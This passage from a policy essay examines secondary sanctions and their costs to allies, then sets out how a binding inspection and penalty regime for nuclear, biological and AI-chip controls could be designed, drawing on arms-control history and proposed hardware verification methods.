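Many governments, including American allies, object that no state should punish foreigners for conduct that is legal where it happens. Kenyon answers that the United States is only deciding whom Americans may do business with. That is fairly persuasive for a bank account in New York, which American law plainly covers, but less so when BIS claims authority over a foreign-made chip bought by a foreign company, merely because American machines helped to make it. The legal argument rarely decides the outcome, because a bank that thinks the penalty is unlawful still has to consider what it could lose.

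Some governments have tried to change that calculation with blocking laws, which forbid their companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. The EU adopted one in 1996 and extended it to the American sanctions on Iran in 2018. BRACE Law Firm's *Secondary US & EU Sanctions against Russia* recounts that European companies still left Iran or cut their business there for fear of secondary sanctions. The French oil company Total explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the blocking law was only €500,000. European governments set up a payment company for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

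China can enforce its blocking rules more forcefully because it can shut a company out of a market that may matter as much as the American one. A multinational might then be penalized by either government for obeying the other. China's reaction to the Affiliates Rule also showed that it can hurt the United States itself in response to a new sanction. American officials therefore have to expect retaliation before they announce a penalty. If they impose one and withdraw it under pressure, their next threat will be less credible than if they had never imposed it.

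The damage to allies can be large even when they are not the target. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule covered it. The Dutch government took control of its major decisions the day after the rule took effect, citing worries about its management. China then blocked exports of Nexperia chips from its factory there, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short. The American rule was not the only cause, since the Dutch had their own reasons for acting, but it made the situation worse.

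Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find the same tension in CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which helped them make quieter submarine propellers. Frustrated by weak enforcement, Washington imposed controls on its own allies, which caused crises in the alliances. Lind and Mastanduno expect this to recur with China, because America's partners have more at stake in trade with China and less in the military rivalry.

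Penalties probably do political damage, but the Toshiba affair shows that they can also work. After Congress restricted Toshiba's sales in the United States, Japan raised its own penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. The pressure worked partly because Japan depended on its alliance with the United States and shared the alliance's purpose. Malaysia and the Emirates have weaker reasons to yield to such pressure, and China has none.

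The last objection is that each use of the dollar as a weapon gives other countries a reason to stop using the currency. The dollar's share of the world's disclosed currency reserves fell from about 71 percent in 1999 to less than 60 percent in the 2020s. Much of that decline came before the sanctions on Russia, and central banks moved much of the money into the currencies of American allies, so sanctions cannot be the main explanation. Jiao and Wei's evidence on the renminbi is more worrying for Washington because it shows traders getting around financial sanctions by switching currencies.

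Paying in renminbi does not protect a bank that also needs dollars. The Chinese banks that turned away Russian customers in 2024 could have settled the payments in their own currency, but they still thought the risk was too high. An evader is safer using a bank with no dollar business to lose, such as Kunlun, but these banks are small, slow and expensive to use. If the United States keeps the threat of secondary sanctions for serious cases, such as weapons parts and very large chip diversions, few governments will think it worthwhile to build many more of them. If it also uses the threat in ordinary trade disputes, such banks will become a normal part of many countries' financial systems.

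## Designing a regime with binding inspection and penalties

Binding verification is inspection that a party cannot refuse or delay without a consequence fixed in advance. Threatening a bank's dollar business can make defiance expensive, but someone must first have the right to request an inspection, and the other party must know the penalty for refusing. None of the nuclear, biological or chip control regimes fully meets this standard. IAEA inspectors have legal rights of access, but the penalty for shutting them out depends on votes by the agency's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council. American officials can blacklist a chip buyer within months, but they can enter a foreign data centre only with the host government's permission.

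### The six parts

A binding regime needs six parts, and each depends on the ones before it. Inspectors cannot look for missing chips until someone has declared how many there should be, and a penalty is hard to justify without a finding.

| Part | Main choices | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete declarations | Everything, or only what exceeds a threshold | Paperwork for honest firms; disclosure of sensitive sites | Corrections that arrive only after inspectors or spies have found something |
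| A record of custody | Seals, serial numbers or a register; entries by the seller alone or by both sides | Staff and equipment for every transfer | A growing number of items whose location nobody has confirmed recently |
| Short-notice access to any relevant site | Hours or weeks of notice; a yearly limit on visits or none | Interrupted work and exposed secrets | A lengthening gap between request and entry |
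| Independent technical evidence | Samples, sensors, trade records or intelligence | Research, equipment and false alarms | Equipment that misses a violation staged to test it |
| A finding without the accused's consent | A majority vote, a vote that can only stop a case, or a technical panel | Fewer willing members; some wrongful findings | Repeated postponement despite clear evidence |
| Penalties fixed in advance | Automatic or discretionary; one large penalty or several rising ones | Lost trade and retaliation | Waivers for useful friends |

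### Declarations and custody

A declaration needs to be narrow enough to be workable but broad enough to prevent legal evasion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would cover only work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, which would spare universities and most firms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes, more pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites too.

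Some evidence supports the pessimistic view. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Leading models are much larger, so a high threshold looks defensible for now. But the agreement should include a procedure for lowering it, because the technology could change faster than the parties could renegotiate the treaty.

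A custody record is more reliable when the people who keep it have different interests. If both seller and buyer must confirm each transfer, one false entry is not enough to hide a diversion, though the two firms could still collude to hide it. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023, so a register could record chips as they leave the factory. Nobody can keep such a register for microbes, so a biological regime would have to record fermenters and growth medium, preferably from suppliers' books, because foreign sales records exposed Iraq's Al Hakam plant.

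### Access and evidence

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt and spying each government would tolerate, rather than seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

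The difference between three and seven visits mattered. Suppose 20 suspicious tremors occurred each year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would give them a 15 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would give them a 35 percent chance. If the state tested once a year for five years, the chances of catching it at least once would be 56 and 88 percent.

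Physical access and verification technology can partly replace each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that visits to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But visits are less useful when they are delayed. In 2020 Iran took about seven months to grant access under a protocol that allows 24 hours, so a regime should publish how long each access request takes.

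Technical evidence is most useful when the inspected party plays no part in producing it, which is hard to arrange. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering queries. Software then flagged anything that differed from this reference recording. With a complete reference, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within about three seconds.

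With a badly assembled reference, the detector missed all 188 and gave no sign of a fault. Kimpson found that an operator could also cause a silent failure by running forbidden work while inspectors made the reference recording. Inspectors can test for silent failure by giving the monitor some training they know about. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the one with the badly assembled reference flagged 0.17 percent. The test did not expose every kind of corruption, so inspectors would also need to control what the chip does during the recording. Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, and he did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

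### Findings and penalties

A new regime could adapt the chemical treaty's voting rule for inspections, so that a finding stands unless a large majority rejects it. It could also decide whether a state admitted inspectors by the deadline separately from whether the state is building a weapon, two questions that governments tend to combine. The weapon question takes judgement, but a technical panel could settle the deadline question within a day. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

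The panel would still need a rule for weak evidence. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a single alarm could not justify even a phone call. Simultaneous alarms from hundreds of connected chips might justify a visit, but a finding should require more, such as records that do not match what the inspectors saw.

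The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came close to fixing a penalty in advance. Under its snapback procedure, any participating government could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But Russia and China rejected the result, and Iran still kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites. The procedure could not make governments enforce the sanctions. Because they all returned at once, the Council also had less to threaten next.

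Smaller penalties would be easier to impose, and a small penalty that is likely to be imposed can deter better than a large one that isn't. Daley suggests starting with extra inspections and then suspending market access. For chips, a missed inspection could automatically stop the next delivery.

The speed of detection and enforcement also matters. Daley warns that detection is of little use if it comes only after a developer has trained and copied the model. Under the current US procedure, an uncooperative company has at least 120 days before BIS begins to move it to the Entity List. In that time, an operator with about 760 H100 chips could complete roughly four-fifths of a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3.

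### What several checks can catch together

Three mediocre checks can make a good system if they are independent. If they detect 40, 50 and 60 percent of diversions, a diversion escapes all three with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 percent, so together they detect 88 percent. But if all three start from the same false declaration, they may detect nothing. For example, if a company left a warehouse off its declared list, a customs audit, a site visit and an electronic roll call that all worked from that list would pass the company.

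Real checks usually fall between full independence and full dependence on the same information. If three checks together detect 88 percent of diversions, but a diverter can defeat all three in 30 percent of cases by falsifying a shared declaration, the detection rate drops to about 62 percent. Adding a fourth check that detects half of diversions but relies on the same declaration raises the rate only to 66 percent. Adding instead a check that detects only 20 percent but does not use the declaration raises it to 69 percent. Employee tips and supplier records are therefore valuable even when they are patchy.

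Layers also have to cover the same route. A cheater will choose the easiest way around the rules, so Baker and colleagues judge a regime by its weakest part. If inspectors would detect 88 percent of violations at declared data centres but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, a well-informed cheater will build a hidden one and face a 20 percent chance of detection. Baker and colleagues admit that this rule of thumb does not account for a cheater who spreads small violations over several routes.

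One proposal for AI verification has six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle check both declared and hidden activity. The proposal's description of the layers as "largely independent" seems fair for a whistleblower and a power meter, but it is less convincing for interviews and whistleblowing, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both.

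### Why fermenters and data centres are harder than reactors

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties explain why some technologies are hard to inspect. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When use is widespread, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology with low distinguishability and high integration falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to detect cheating reveals more than states will accept.

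An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. But nuclear technology is a niche, so someone who inspects a power station learns very little about a country's tanks or its car industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about secrets outside it, and West Germany later accepted inspections.

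A fermenter fails on both counts. But the chemical industry is just as widespread, and governments agreed to inspect it. Chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, so inspections threatened company secrets more than military ones. That suggests negotiators can overcome concerns about commercial secrecy, and that technology was not the only reason the 2001 biological protocol failed.

Data centres are easy to find because they are large, hot and use a lot of power. But the same chips can be used to run a chatbot or plan a military campaign, and more and more industries use them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" is a fundamentally flawed idea for the models that underlie most AI products. Daley is less pessimistic and places large clusters of chips between missile silos and biotechnology.

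If an agreement banned military uses of AI, inspectors would have to understand what each program was for, and Vaynman and Volpe's argument would be very strong. If it limited total computing, or only required states to report it, inspectors would not need to know what the programs were for. But the agreement would have to include military data centres, which governments will be least willing to open. Exempting them would leave a gap much like the one for submarine fuel under nuclear safeguards.

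How easily military and civilian technology can be told apart can also change. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched space rockets and nuclear missiles from similar pads. They later moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them, which happened to make the two easy to tell apart, and in the 1970s they agreed on missile limits without on-site inspections. Vaynman and Volpe hope for a similar change with AI, and propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to use separate hardware, safety protocols or a technical watermark. This could reassure rivals who want reassurance, but it would do less about a government that wants to hide a military system, since that government could leave the watermark off.

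### How inspectors could see less and still learn enough

Under managed access, a factory can cover its equipment, switch off screens, or limit inspectors to a few rooms that they pick at random. At a data centre, inspectors could read serial numbers and measure power without accessing stored data. Whenever the host hides something, it should have to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question, since otherwise it could hide a violation too.

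These precautions work for counting chips, but checking what the chips compute is harder because the code and data are themselves secret. Harack and colleagues describe a method that uses cryptographic commitments. As the data centre runs, equipment turns each piece of data into a short string of characters, which inspectors keep. Nobody can work out the data from the string, but any later change to the data would produce a different string. When inspectors want to check a piece of work, the operator sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the string, run the agreed tests and release only the result.

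*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that would fingerprint all the information entering and leaving a data centre, without relying on any processor that both sides have to trust. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

The neutral data centre would be an extraordinary target because it would handle rival governments' most valuable secrets. Even a perfect system would reveal something through its results. Daley notes that a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to an intelligence agency that combines them with satellite images and hiring data. As AI gets better at such inferences, governments may offer inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt about compliance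 and leads the other side to ask for more access. Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder. Daley proposes that the parties test in advance how much the system leaks, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and give the inspected side an auditable record of what inspectors collected. He concedes that nobody knows whether these safeguards would hold up against a determined state.

### What is ready for data centres now

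Ansari rates 20 proposed ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The methods available today are mostly the least sophisticated.

| Method | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Available now | Too much labour for continuous checking |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Can start quickly | Depend on people who may be loyal or afraid |
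| Cloud companies' records and electricity use | Available now for rough checks | Cannot reliably show what a computation was for |
| Chip registers and software location checks | Need engineering but no new science | Say little about how owners use the chips |
| Sensors and network devices outside the chip | Perhaps months for a first device, years for wide use | Nobody has tested them at scale against a hostile state |
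| Meters built into the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread | Older chips lack them; buyers may suspect hidden functions |
| Joint approval of each training run by several governments | Only an idea | No prototype; one government could stall everyone |

If chip designers had begun serious work on built-in meters in December 2026, those estimates would put widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer devices outside the chip, which older factories can make and both sides can take apart. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

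The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that other experts' estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The optimists seem more likely to be right about building a device than about securing it. Making a sensor that works in a friendly laboratory is fairly ordinary engineering, but it is harder to keep one secure when a rival government's engineers have had it in their building for a year. The Board also warns that confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's data, is probably not secure against every state.

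Governments could begin testing verification methods before they agree on a treaty. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs the same kind of joint work in much shorter cycles. He imagines a first agreement between the United States and China that would only require each to declare very large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Neither would have to stop training, which makes the agreement weaker but easier to accept. He doubts that a country confident of a lasting lead would accept even that.

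### The case against

Strict inspection may drive away the states that most need inspecting, and so catch fewer violators than a milder regime would. Suppose ten governments might cheat. If nine of them join a mild regime that detects 40 percent of violations, inspectors would catch between three and four on average. If only three join a strict regime that detects 90 percent, inspectors would catch fewer than three on average.

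Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker also found no known major failure in the strongest systems, although some of their predecessors had missed serious violations. An undetected failure would not appear in the record, but the finding still supports starting with modest powers that members can expand, such as the power to inspect a few data centres, instead of waiting until everyone will accept the full set.

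A second objection is that the IAEA's inspectors enter countries that agreed to admit them, while American chip controls bind companies in countries that never agreed to anything. This is a practical weakness as well as a moral one. If a state that has signed refuses inspectors, other governments can hold it to its agreement, but Malaysia would break no promise by declining to enforce an American rule. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that when countries act alone, people exploit gaps between jurisdictions to get around the rules. Objections would be stronger still if Washington could switch off chips remotely. Ansari thinks many states would find it unacceptable for one authority to have that power.

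Countries did not consent to nuclear inspection entirely freely, because the NPT's supply rule required those without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors for any reactor they imported. Chip suppliers could offer a similar bargain. Importing governments would then have agreed to the terms, which they have not done under the present rules.

The third objection is that chips may matter less as software improves. Chatham House points to DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model at low cost despite limits on its computing power. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then three years from now 760 chips could do what takes about 6,000 today, and a fixed threshold would cover less and less of what it was meant to control. Lowering the threshold would bring thousands of ordinary businesses under the regime.

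Chip controls can preserve a country's lead even while better software improves everyone's abilities, because those with the most chips benefit too. The controls are much worse at keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because it will eventually need few enough chips to escape notice. Chatham House recommends adding controls on who can use advanced models and at what scale. That would help with models that companies run on their own servers, but not with those that anyone can download. Daley would treat large training runs as a warning sign for the next few years, and expects that inspectors will have to watch something else later.

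### Reasons to join

Penalties alone give a state no reason to sign up, so a regime needs to offer something as well. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it finished stocking in 2019. A state can buy from the reserve if its normal supply has broken down, it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the agency's board has no open safeguards issue with it. The reserve was meant to guarantee countries fuel so that they would have less reason to build their own enrichment plants. The commercial market has kept working, so no country appears to have needed the reserve so far. It has therefore probably not changed many decisions.

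Assured supply could be worth more to chip buyers, who have faced shortages and sudden changes in American rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests reserving access to large-scale computing for certified developers from participating countries. Malaysia, which wants data centres and lacks records of who imports chips, might accept a register and short-notice visits in return for quick and predictable licences. Its government would then have its own reason to find smugglers, because smuggling would put everyone else's supply at risk.

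The benefit should arrive gradually. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing but conditional on good behaviour. A supplier could deliver an order of 10,000 chips in four batches and require a clean inspection before each new batch. A buyer who diverted the first batch would lose the other 7,500 chips if inspectors noticed. Rented computing is even easier to withdraw, since the supplier keeps the hardware. Technology that lets a country make the controlled item itself is a poor reward, because the supplier cannot take it back.

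Companies also have reasons to take part. Vaynman and Volpe observe that firms have joined restrictive groups to earn higher prices from governments, avoid exclusion from profitable markets and get help with compliance costs. Many DNA suppliers support mandatory screening out of similar self-interest.

Incentives will not persuade every government. One that wants its own chip industry, as China's does, will not give up much for a promise of imports, and one set on building a bomb will not be satisfied with reactor fuel. Other governments will mainly doubt whether the supplier will keep its promises. The United States has announced, suspended and rewritten its chip rules several times since January 2025, and Chatham House argues that this makes it hard for allies to plan. A government that opens its data centres to inspectors would reasonably want a licence that lasts as long as the equipment,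 and compensation if the United States cuts off supplies without a finding that the government broke the rules.
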